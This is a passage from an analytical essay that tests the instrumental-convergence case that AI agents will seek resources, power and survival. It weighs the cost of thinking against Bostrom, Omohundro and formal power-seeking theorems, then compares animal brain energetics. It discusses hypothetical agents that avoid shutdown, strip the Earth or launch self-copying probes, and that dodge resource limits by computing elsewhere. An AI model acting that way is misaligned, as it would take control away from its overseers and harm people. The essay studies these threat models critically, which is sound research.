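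We can put these distributions into the stopping example. The exponential distribution below has an average of 1. The Pareto distribution has a minimum of 1 and β = 2, and its figures are approximate.

| Distribution of values | Draws at 0.01 each | Total spending | Draws at 0.0001 each | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, from 0 to 1 | 9 | 0.09 | 99 | 0.0099 |
| Exponential | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
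| Pareto | 7,850 | 79 | 78.5 million | 7,850 |

When thinking becomes a hundred times cheaper, spending on it falls by about nine-tenths for the agent with bounded options, stays the same in the exponential case, and rises a hundredfold in the Pareto case. An agent facing Pareto-distributed options would want more energy even if thinking had become cheaper because of a more efficient method. So the argument from the cost of thinking is weak for an agent choosing between known brands of printer, and much stronger for agents with open-ended problems, such as inventing new technology, if a few of the possible solutions are enormously valuable.

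### Bostrom's qualifications

Bostrom accepted that the drawbacks of pursuing the instrumental goals he described can outweigh the benefits. For example, an agent might prefer less knowledge and intelligence because they take time and effort to acquire and need extra storage and processing. Like Omohundro, he thought an agent might discard rarely used parts of its goals to save storage.

Bostrom made a similar point about consistency. An agent whose probabilities don't add up properly could accept a set of bets that is certain to lose it money. But an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, has little to lose by keeping its inconsistent beliefs and may save itself the effort of fixing them.

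An agent also has to use resources to obtain better technology, learn to use it and make it work with what it already has. Bostrom wrote that acquiring more resources may often not be worth the investment for agents that lack the technology to acquire them easily or turn them into something useful. This exception could cover many agents, including most of those with ordinary machines and a limited budget.

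Bostrom nevertheless rejected the idea that a superintelligence without rivals would stop at some modest level, such as enough computing power to run its own mind, because acquiring more would take very few resources. Once an agent could build a spacecraft that copies itself, it could settle much of the uninhabited universe with a single successful launch. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend that planet or calculate better ways of running it. He argued that this expansion might continue indefinitely despite steeply diminishing returns, because each acquisition would take fewer resources than the last.

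An agent that cares less about results the further away they are wouldn't necessarily stop acquiring resources. Bostrom pointed out that if a probe is launched 100 million years from now, such an agent discounts the resources spent on the launch as well as the benefit. But the agent still has to wait between spending those resources and using what the probe finds, so it discounts the benefit more. An investment that costs 1 now and returns 2 in ten years is a poor one for an agent that discounts by 10 per cent a year, because the return is worth only about 0.77 to it today.

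### Testing the 32-paperclip case

Another example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that "if". Suppose success is worth 1 and there is a 10 per cent chance of a mistake. Each check, with any repair it leads to, makes a remaining mistake ten times less likely. If a check costs 0.0001, the agent should make three, because a fourth would add only 0.00009 to the expected value. If the cost of a check fell by a factor of a million, the agent should make nine, but their total cost would fall from 0.0003 to less than a billionth.

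Cohen and Zhao (2014), in *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection*, found the same pattern in a more realistic search. Their decision maker must find one abnormal component among several, such as the part of a computer network an intruder has broken into. Each observation costs *c*, and naming the wrong component costs 1. As *c* approaches zero, the best average number of observations grows in proportion to log(1/*c*), and the combined cost of observations and mistakes shrinks toward zero. Making *c* very small therefore adds only a few observations, but if *c* is exactly zero, the decision maker can keep observing forever.

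The self-copying spacecraft is a harder case because the agent only has to launch it once, so it doesn't have to justify each extra planet separately. But after three checks, the chance of a mistake is 0.0001, so all the later checks together can't be worth more than that. The agent should launch the spacecraft for the sake of checking only if what it gives up to do so is worth less than 0.0001.

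The cost could be that low for an agent that cares only about its 32 paperclips. It has no other use for its time or energy, so it loses nothing by spending them unless doing so endangers the paperclips, which could happen if people responded to the launch by trying to shut the agent down. Building a stronger vault might be a better use of its effort than counting again, but that would also take resources.

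An agent with a second goal has a reason to stop checking, because the resources it uses to check are no longer available for that goal. Even a slight preference for using less electricity would make it stop at some point. According to *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026), an agent that removes every conceivable risk from a trivial task has ignored the resources its deliberation uses. The paper proposes measuring the waste by dividing the effort the agent used by the minimum needed.

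Designers could add such a cost on purpose. Omohundro suggested giving systems goals with built-in limits on resource use, but expected the systems would still face pressure to get more. That pressure would depend on what the limit covers. If it covers all the electricity used for the task, exceeding it would count against the agent's goal. If it covers only the electricity used by the agent's computer, running the checks on someone else's computer would still help.

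Bostrom's reply therefore works for an agent that has a single goal and can acquire resources with almost no setback to that goal. It gives much less reason to expect unlimited acquisition from agents that have other things to do.

### What strengthens the case for acquiring resources

The resources an agent uses just to stay able to think matter most when its goal will take a long time. If it has 100 units of energy and uses 10 a year this way, it will run out in ten years, so for a longer project it must find more energy or reduce its capacity to think. The sea squirt, which Bostrom cites, does the latter by digesting part of its brain after it settles on a rock. An agent that will still have difficult decisions to make would lose capacity it needs if it did the same.

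Easy access to resources matters most when the agent also has an open-ended goal. Bostrom argues that an agent with fairly unbounded goals, in a position to become the first superintelligence, would place a very high value on improving its own thinking because it could shape the future according to its preferences.

Rivals can make an agent use a lot of resources on a problem with a limited prize, and can keep that total from falling when each step of thinking takes fewer resources. Suppose two agents draw options at random, and whichever finds the better one wins a prize worth 1. If one makes *n* draws and the other makes *m*, the first wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). If each draw uses resources worth *c*, neither agent can gain by changing its number of draws when both make 1/(4*c*). That is 25 draws each when *c* is 0.01, and 2,500 each when *c* is 0.0001. In both cases, each agent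 uses resources worth 0.25 and wins only half the time. An agent with no rival would have used 0.09 in the first case and 0.0099 in the second.

Omohundro argues that an agent will want to acquire resources quickly because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. But Bostrom notes that a latecomer may have nothing left to acquire if competing agents have already secured everything within reach. He adds that the strategic considerations between powerful agents are not yet well understood.

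### What weakens it

An agent has to think in order to acquire resources, so a high cost of thinking also raises the cost of acquiring them. The chess program with two seconds left needs that time to choose a move and can't use it to plan how to get a faster processor. In the stopping example with a cost of 0.01 per draw, extra computing power could never be worth more than 0.19 to the agent. If planning how to get it took 19 draws' worth of thinking, that would cancel out even the largest possible gain, and the agent would do better not to start. But a large organisation that expects to make thousands of similar decisions could spread the cost of planning over all of them.

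An agent also has to maintain and protect the resources it acquires. More computers cost more to repair and maintain, and a store of energy may attract thieves. Omohundro suggested that a weak system could protect its energy by scrambling it with a key that only it holds. If a stronger system attacked, the weaker one would throw away the key, leaving the energy useless to the attacker. The stronger system would then have a reason to trade instead. But this defence is extra work that an agent with smaller reserves might not need to do.

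Bostrom observed that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for its own intelligence and knowledge. In the stopping example, an adviser who charged 0.05 and always picked an option worth 0.9 would leave the agent with 0.85, compared with 0.81 if it made nine draws itself. The agent would still need to pay the adviser, so it might want money instead of computers. If the advice were free, it would need neither for this decision.

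## What the formal results on power-seeking assume about thinking

Premise 6 is that agents act on their reasons to acquire resources. Several researchers have tried to prove that agents would do this, or would seek power more generally, whatever their goals. Any such proof requires an assumption about how an agent chooses, and most of these researchers assume that it finds the best available plan without using any time, energy or memory to look for it.

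An agent like that acts on every reason it has, so a proof that assumes such an agent can't also be evidence for premise 6. The assumption also implies that thinking uses no resources, whereas the agent is supposed to want resources because thinking uses them.

### Stripping a region for its resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a set of separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and the actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent sends there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score.

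Their main idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that may need some resources to start but eventually replaces them and produces new ones. For example, solar panels eventually generate as much energy as was used to make them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would provide the resources for a better result elsewhere than it could otherwise get, then every best plan extracts resources from that region. This is also true if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

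The Bit Universe is a toy version of this. Each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which ruins it and releases one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a cell. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about one region of four 0s and is indifferent to another region of four cells. Using only the first region, it has to burn two cells to flip the other two, leaving two 1s. If it burns the second region instead, it can flip all four cells in the first.

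Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude from this that anyone who expects a powerful AI with no interest in humans to leave us alone has to show that stripping the Earth wouldn't be worth the resources it used. They find that claim implausible, because sunlight alone delivers around ten million joules a day to each square metre of land. Space holds far more energy, but that wouldn't make the agent leave the Earth alone, since it could take energy from both.

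Planning uses no resources in this model. The agent already has the best plan, and in the Bit Universe it spends energy only on flipping cells. As an illustration, suppose instead that working out which cell to burn next uses *t* units of energy, so each burnt cell yields only 1 − *t*. At *t* = 0.5 the agent has to burn two cells for every flip, twice as many as when planning uses no energy. At *t* = 1 burning yields nothing, and the agent leaves the second region alone. So if thinking uses a moderate amount of energy, the agent needs to take more, but if it uses enough, the agent has no reason to take anything.

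Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that maximising expected utility would take something close to omniscience, and that their model can't be used to predict when an agent with limited computing power would start to behave this way. They thought such an agent might have additional instrumental goals, including acquiring computing power and the answers to questions that are hard to compute. They suggested a rough way to include computation in the model, which was to let the agent act only once every hundred turns until it had acquired certain resources, and more often after that. They considered this kind of fix ad hoc and left a better one to future work.

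### Why most reward functions favour staying active

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The model has a finite number of states, and the agent's action in each state determines where it goes next, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number. The discount rate γ sets how much the agent values later rewards. At 0 it looks only one step ahead, and near 1 it values the distant future almost as much as the present. An optimal policy picks the best action in every state.

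They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect starting from *s*, and E averages over the reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s*, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

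If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

The main theorems don't depend on that choice of distribution. They cover all the ways of shuffling any given reward function's rewards among the states. If one action leads to a set of possible futures that contains a copy of everything a second action leads to, and the agent can't reach either set by another route, then at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

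Turner and colleagues proved that, for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, most reward functions favour avoiding any given final state. Shutdown is usually a single final state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads straight to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, including many unrelated to the usual score.

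The agent's patience matters. At γ = 0 it cares only about the reward in the next state, so the number of options beyond that state doesn't affect its choice.

The formal results concern options and shutdown. The claim that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents is a conjecture. In one constructed example, the action that leads to the more powerful state is usually not optimal. One action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because power is an average, so it reflects how much an agent would gain as well as how often.

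Planning uses no resources here either, because *V*\* assumes the agent already has the best policy. Turner and colleagues note that this leads to odd results. For example, someone buying a lottery ticket has the power to win by the formal definition, because they could pick the winning ticket, even though they don't know which one it is.

An appendix therefore replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows about. In its example, the agent goes left or right and then on to a final state. The left has two final states, both easy to reach. The right has three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. With uniformly distributed rewards, an optimal agent has power 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions can reach only one final state on the right, so its power there is 1/2, less than the 2/3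 it has on the left.

The same agent's power at the start is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. This is good support for the idea that better thinking helps with most goals, since the environment stays the same and only the agent's knowledge improves. But the agent uses no resources to improve, so the example can't show whether better thinking would be worth the resources it takes.

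### Agents that don't plan at all

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, which limits what a theorem about optimal policies can predict. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the argument to many other ways of making decisions.

A simplified version of Pac-Man has three outcomes: a ghost, a cherry and an apple. A decision rule has settings, such as a utility for each outcome. If the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a rule that maximises utility goes to the ghost. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry sends it to the cherry, and swapping those of the ghost and the apple sends it to the apple. Each setting that leads to the ghost can be rearranged in these two ways to lead to fruit, and no two ghost settings produce the same rearrangement. So at least twice as many settings lead to fruit as to the ghost.

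A rule is retargetable if rearranging its settings can redirect it in this way. If each setting that favours one set of outcomes has *n* rearrangements of its own that favour another set, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the second set.

Retargetable rules can be simple. One that picks among the three outcomes at random gets fruit two-thirds of the time. Another takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1, so five settings out of six lead to survival. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always goes to the ghost, because changing its settings has no effect.

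Turner and Tadepalli also treat training as a decision rule, with the reward function as its setting and the trained system's behaviour as its outcome. They speculate that learning methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, because a useful method is one that people can direct at many tasks.

This extension answers the objection that real agents aren't optimal, and it doesn't assume that planning takes no resources, since some of the rules involve no planning. But it does so by counting behaviour that has little to do with premise 6. An agent following the random rule usually survives because two of the three listed outcomes involve being alive, not because survival is useful. If we listed death by each of the game's four ghosts as a separate outcome, the same agent would die two-thirds of the time.

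### Comparing options when the goal is unknown

Tarsney tries to avoid special assumptions about rewards and environments. He uses decision trees, in which an agent makes a series of choices interspersed with chance events. Each plan gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to every final outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. The agent's utilities are random. Every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, and any pattern of preferences is possible except indifference to everything.

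If one branch of the tree offers every lottery that another branch offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose the larger branch, but not certain to, because the extra lotteries may be no use to it. If the larger branch extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power could extend an agent's options in every direction, since they help with almost anything, but he admits that this idealises quite a lot. He treats improvements to the agent's thinking as a kind of information, because they let it learn more from evidence it already has.

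These results come closest to the usefulness claim, but they require that the agent can get the extra options without giving anything up. Suppose the agent has to use energy on planning to reach the larger branch. It can then no longer bring about any outcome in which it still has that energy, so the larger branch doesn't include everything that the smaller one offered. Tarsney himself notes that most real choices involve trade-offs, and that one real set of options will rarely if ever include everything in another.

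When the outcome probabilities an agent can bring about on two branches don't match, it may be impossible to say which branch gives more power. For example, with ten possible outcomes, the agent might be able to rule out any one outcome on the first branch, leaving the other nine equally likely, and to raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 on the second, leaving each of the rest at 1/12.

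An agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes and hates the tenth prefers the first branch, where it can be sure of avoiding the tenth. On the second branch, it would face that outcome with probability 1/12. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the second branch, where its chance of success is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

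Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can nearly always get what it wants. Tarsney's results are therefore more informative about an agent with a real chance of controlling everything than about one with powerful rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

### Gallow's biases and the missing actions

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow uses a similar method but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow's agent is superintelligent and perfectly rational, and it assigns an independent random value to every complete history of the world. Knowing how much it likes one history therefore doesn't help us predict how much it likes another. Given any two plans, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either.

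With three or more plans, some are more likely than others to be the best. One bias is toward plans that leave less to chance. A plan's expected utility is an average over the histories it could lead to, and averages vary less than single values do. If the values follow a bell curve, the expected utility of a plan that is certain to produce one history varies about 1.4 times as widely as that of a plan with an even chance of producing either of two. A plan whose expected utility varies more is more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst.

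The agent is also biased toward having more choices later. Suppose someone offers it a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. Each of the ten plans is equally likely to be the best, and nine of them begin by waiting, so the agent waits on the first day nine times out of ten. Gallow also found that in many decisions the agent would tend to keep its current desires, in agreement with Bostrom.

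Agents had no general bias toward acquiring resources, improving their own thinking or staying alive. An agent that improves its thinking may leave more to chance, because it can't predict what it will choose once it is smarter. A preference for having future choices can also be dangerous. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe exit, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent that commits to a plan at the start will probably play, because most of the available plans begin that way.

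Critics have replied that none of these decisions includes an action that, like acquiring resources, would make many later actions more effective. Even odds between any two complete plans also don't rule out a bias toward one first step. In the prize game, any two plans are evenly matched, yet nine out of ten begin in the same way. If building a better tool on the first day opened up nine plans out of ten, and each plan was equally predictable, the agent would build the tool nine times out of ten. In a less predictable world, the bias against leaving things to chance could reduce that figure, but Gallow's propositions don't establish by how much.

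The critics also doubt that the values of different histories are independent. An agent that cares about paperclips will value a history with 1,000 of them about as much as one with 1,001.

The critics are right that finding no bias toward resources means little if the decisions contain no resources. But Gallow does show that random desires and perfect rationality alone aren't enough to produce such a bias. It has to come from facts about the environment, such as how many later plans a resource makes possible and what it takes to get it.

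### From useful to catastrophic

Even an agent that pursues resources may stop well short of a dangerous amount. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad distinguishes a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many intelligent agents would pursue things like power so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. He says he could use the money from a bank robbery, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

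He raises several objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem to support this claim. One is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, and the step from there to accumulating resources is only a conjecture. Another is that power in their sense is compatible with harmless aims, since an agent that wants to save the whales will try to put itself in a good position to save them.

Another objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. Perhaps agents would enter, in which case designers have an easy way to retire them. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much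 the same and treat them like a single shutdown state. In that case, counting states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, and we have less reason to trust the original argument.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also questions the use of shuffled rewards. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of those numbers would favour staying active. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

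Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that designers don't pick reward functions at random, but think it may still be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is then about training. Resolving it would require evidence about which goals training produces, which a theorem that gives every rearrangement equal weight can't provide.

### Charging the agent for thinking

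To see what a cost of thinking could change, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay active and choose between two states. The rewards for shutdown and for the two active states are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all three. Shutdown has the highest reward in 1/3 of cases, so staying active is best in the other 2/3.

Now suppose that staying active means the agent has to keep thinking, which lowers its own payoff by *k*. It stays active only if the better of the two active states is still worth more than shutdown after subtracting *k*. If the better state is worth *m*, this happens with probability *m* − *k* (or never, if *m* is below *k*). The higher of two uniform draws has density 2*m*, so the share of cases in which the agent stays active is:

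∫ 2*m*(*m* − *k*) d*m*, from *m* = *k* to 1, = 2/3 − *k* + *k*³/3

| Cost of staying active (*k*) | Share of cases in which staying active wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |

Once *k* passes about 0.17, most reward functions favour shutting down. Adding active states raises this threshold. With nine active states instead of two, it is about 0.4, but it can't exceed 0.5 however many states are added.

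The shuffling method gives a similar reversal. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be arranged in six ways, and without a cost, staying active is better in four of them. A cost of 4 leaves that number unchanged, but a cost of 6 reduces it to two.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Turner and colleagues. We could account for the resources that thinking uses by lowering the rewards of the active states, and the theorem would still hold. But it would hold because some of the shuffles move that reduction to the shutdown state, even though an agent that has shut down no longer uses resources to think.

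The calculation assumes that the cost lowers the agent's own payoff. If a company pays the electricity bill and the agent's goal doesn't include it, *k* is zero for the agent, and staying active is again the better choice in 2/3 of cases. The calculation also assumes that the cost differs between the options. If thinking costs the same on a branch with one active state as on a branch with two, the larger branch is the better choice in 2/3 of cases, whatever the cost.

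A larger branch may need more thinking, though. Gallow points out that a longer menu of options takes more deliberation, so it isn't irrational to prefer a short one. Suppose the agent knows what shutdown is worth but loses 0.01 for each active state it evaluates. As in the earlier stopping example, evaluating nine states leaves it with 0.81 on average, so it stays active whenever shutdown is worth less than that. If it had to evaluate 99 states, it would lose 0.99 and be left with nothing on average. But the extra ninety states make the agent worse off only if it can't easily ignore them and evaluate just nine.

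A cost of thinking can also have the opposite effect, by giving the agent a reason to acquire something that removes the cost. Suppose a stock of energy would cover all the thinking the agent needs to do, and acquiring it lowers the agent's payoff by a fixed amount. The agent will want the stock if that amount is less than *k* and staying active is still better than shutdown after the reduction.

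| Cost of staying active (*k*) | Price of the stock | Share that stay active | Share that acquire the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.2 | not available | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Agents are most likely to stay active when thinking uses no resources, but then they have no use for the stock. When thinking uses resources and the stock is easy to acquire, nearly as many agents stay active, and all of them acquire it. If the stock is hard or impossible to acquire, the resources needed for thinking only make more agents shut down.

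Gallow argues that saying a superintelligent agent would face very low costs of this kind is already a claim about its desires, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want. This is only partly right for thinking, because the number of joules a calculation takes depends on the hardware and the method, not on what the agent wants. How much the agent minds losing those joules does depend on its goal. An agent that wants digits of pi will mind more than one that only has to fetch some milk.

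## How animal species pay for large brains

Adult animals satisfy both parts of premise 4. Their thinking uses their own energy, and they die if they can't feed their brains. They can also affect their supply by looking for more food. Brain size varies enough among species to compare them. For their body size, birds and mammals have brains about ten times as large on average as those of fishes, amphibians and reptiles (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023, *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*).

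If thinking that uses a lot of resources generally leads to acquiring more of them, species with large brains should take in more energy than similar species with small ones. They could instead use less energy for other organs, growth or raising young. A species "pays" for a large brain only in the sense that its members manage to survive and breed with one. It doesn't choose how to meet the brain's energy needs.

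### The brain's energy bill

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest (*Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes*). Other primates use 8 to 10 per cent of their energy on the brain, and other mammals 3 to 5 per cent (*Understanding Human Physiological Limitations and Societal Pressures in Favor of Overeating*).

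The brain's share of resting energy use is much higher in children, whose brains approach full size long before their bodies do. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* used brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain takes up at each age. The share is 52.5 per cent in boys and 59.8 per cent in girls at birth, and it peaks at about 66 per cent later in childhood.

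Across species, the energy a brain uses rises in proportion to its number of neurons, according to *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*. Brain tissue uses about 240 kilocalories per kilogram per day (Bezerra, Helle and colleagues, 2024, *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*). A human brain of 1.35 kilograms therefore uses about 320 kilocalories a day, or roughly 3 to 4 kilocalories for each billion of its some 90 billion neurons.

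This average covers large differences between parts of the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about 80 per cent of the neurons but uses only about 10 per cent of the energy, according to *From fossils to mind*. The cerebral cortex contains about 20 per cent of the neurons and uses nearly 60 per cent of the energy. By these figures, a neuron in the cortex uses more than twenty times as much energy as one in the cerebellum.

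Most of the energy a brain uses goes to upkeep. Neurons also use energy to send signals, so some of the demand depends on what the brain is doing, but van Schaik and colleagues describe the brain's needs as nearly constant. An animal can't reduce the brain's energy supply when food runs out, and an interruption usually does lasting damage. Starving mammals protect the brain over other tissues, which biologists call brain sparing. In famines, people lose muscle and fat while their brain tissue stays largely intact. An animal with a large brain therefore can't get through a food shortage by thinking less. It needs a steady food supply or large reserves, and a species with neither needs a smaller brain.

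### Two accounts of where the energy comes from

In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that a smaller gut freed up energy for the larger human brain. Humans did not seem to use more energy at rest than other mammals of the same size, so some other part of the body had to use less. The gut uses a lot of energy and is smaller in humans than expected for a primate of our size. Aiello and Wheeler suggested that our ancestors moved to richer foods, which a smaller gut could digest.

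An animal that lives on leaves can't easily save energy by having a smaller gut. *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates* (Huang, Yu and Liao, 2018) explains that herbivores need long, bulky guts to hold poor food long enough to digest it.

Bezerra and colleagues' figures for other tissues show why Aiello and Wheeler looked for energy savings in an organ with a high metabolic rate. The last column, calculated by simple division, is the amount of each tissue an animal would have to lose to feed one more kilogram of brain.

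| Tissue | Kilocalories per kilogram per day | Loss needed to feed 1 kg of brain |
|---|---|---|
| Heart and kidneys | 440 | 0.5 kg |
| Brain | 240 | – |
| Muscle | 13 | 18 kg |
| Fat | 4.5 | 53 kg |

Aiello and Wheeler thought that muscle was an unlikely source for this reason. Others have disagreed, because muscle makes up 30 to 40 per cent of a person's mass and in total uses about as much energy at rest as the brain. Humans also have less muscle than other primates of similar size.

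In 2009 Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik proposed a broader explanation, the expensive brain framework. According to this framework, a species can meet the energy needs of a larger brain by taking in more energy, using less for other functions, or both. These other functions include digestion, movement, growth and reproduction.

The wider account is more plausible but harder to refute. It fits large-brained species that have small guts, that have few young, or that show no visible energy savings but eat more. A real test has to measure the whole energy budget, and most comparisons between species measure only a few parts of it.

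### Brain against gut

Early tests of the expensive-tissue hypothesis used few species. In 2006, Isler and van Schaik reanalysed Aiello and Wheeler's primate data, adjusting for shared ancestry, and still found that larger brains went with smaller guts. The adjustment matters because closely related species inherit similar bodies, so ten monkey species descended from one small-gutted ancestor do not count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

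*Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) reached a different answer with a larger sample of 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. The sample contained 191 specimens, according to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*. The team compared brain size with the mass of the gut, heart, lungs, liver, kidneys and spleen, controlling for fat-free body mass. Larger brains were not associated with a smaller gut or with a smaller size of any other organ that uses a lot of energy.

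Larger brains did go with less body fat. *Big brains explained* (Potts, 2011), a commentary, described this as the typical trade-off in mammals. But fat uses so little energy that having less of it could hardly have saved enough to run a larger brain directly, as the table shows. Navarrete and colleagues suggested that brains and fat are alternative protections against food shortages, since an animal may survive one either by being clever enough to find food or by living off its fat until the shortage ends.

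This finding complicates the argument that agents will seek resources because thinking uses them. An animal whose brain needs a lot of energy has a reason to build up reserves, yet the mammals whose brains use the most energy for their body size tend to have the smallest fat reserves. A brain that is good at finding food seems to reduce the need to store it. Humans are an exception, since we have large brains and a lot of fat.

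The best evidence for a trade-off between brain size and gut size comes from fish. In *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014) measured the gut length and brain weight of 490 cichlids from 54 species in Lake Tanganyika. After allowing for ancestry, body mass, sex, diet and the depth at which each species lives, they found that species with larger brains had shorter guts.

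The effect was clear but small. Taken at face value, the published coefficient means that a fish with a gut twice as long had a brain about 1 per cent lighter. These fish also have very little brain tissue to supply with energy, since the brain averages only 0.07 per cent of their body mass.

Tsuboi and colleagues also looked for higher energy use in larger-brained fish. They had no direct measurements, so they used depth as a stand-in, because fish that live deeper generally use less energy at rest. Across 71 species, depth had no clear relation to brain size. Deep-living fish may save energy by having less active muscles, in which case depth would be a poor guide to the energy available to the brain.

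Studies of other animals are just as divided. They have found the trade-off between brain and gut in frogs and toads, but not in birds or bats. A cold-blooded animal's brain tissue uses about as much energy as a mammal's, although its whole body uses less than a tenth as much. Saving energy in other parts of the body might therefore matter more for frogs and toads, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

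### Who feeds a growing brain

A young animal's brain needs energy before it is much use. The animal is still learning how to find food, and its brain takes a larger share of its energy than an adult's does. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem and argue that parents solve it by supplying the energy. They count food, milk, the contents of eggs, and warmth or carrying that saves the young energy.

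In the largest test, a study of 1,176 bird species, those whose parents provisioned their young for longer had larger adult brains. Birds that hatch helpless and rely on their parents for food, such as songbirds, start with less developed brains than birds that soon find their own food, such as ducks and chickens, but grow up to have larger brains for their size. Across vertebrates, brain growth slows sharply at about the time parents stop provisioning their young.

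Most mammal mothers raise their young alone, but species in which other animals carry or feed the young tend to have larger brains. Help from fathers is more strongly related to brain size than help from other group members, perhaps because it is more reliable. Among the cichlids, larger-brained species also have larger eggs and care for their young longer, although Tsuboi and colleagues did not find that those species laid fewer eggs.

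Premise 4 therefore fails for the animals whose brains use the most energy relative to their bodies. A nestling's brain uses energy that its parents have to find. The parents need more food because they have young to feed, and this would be true to some extent even if the young had small brains.

### Trade-offs within a species

Comparing members of one species avoids many of the differences that separate a bat from a cow. In *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) dissected 167 Minshan toads from three sites on the Tibetan Plateau, between 2,594 and 3,441 metres above sea level. They expected brains to compete with other organs, especially at the highest site.

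After allowing for body condition, toads with heavier brains also had heavier guts, livers, lungs, kidneys and testes, which is mostly the opposite of a trade-off. The only clear trade-off was between the brain and the ovaries, among the 24 females from the middle site (p = 0.041). This is weak evidence, because the team tested seven organs at three altitudes, and we would expect about one of those 21 tests to give a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

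Deng and colleagues suggest that toads at the highest site had enough food to enlarge several organs at once. But they did not measure the food supply, and body condition was worst at that site. An earlier study of a related species, the Asiatic toad, found smaller brains at high altitude and competition between the brain and other organs.

Two organs can compete for energy even if both tend to be large in the same animals. People with large houses often have expensive cars because some people have more money than others, even though every pound spent on a house leaves one less for a car. Similarly, a well-fed toad can have both a larger brain and a larger liver than a hungry one. To detect the trade-off, researchers have to compare animals with the same energy budget, but they can rarely measure energy budgets in the wild.

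Bezerra and colleagues tried to address such problems statistically in humans. They scanned 70 women of South Asian ancestry in London to measure brain volume, organs, muscle and fat, and used a method designed to reduce errors from poor measurement, hidden common causes and reverse causation. They estimated that greater investment in the brain reduced investment in lean tissue by 0.41 units, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 1.13 to an increase of 0.23. The estimate for fat was also negative and even less certain.

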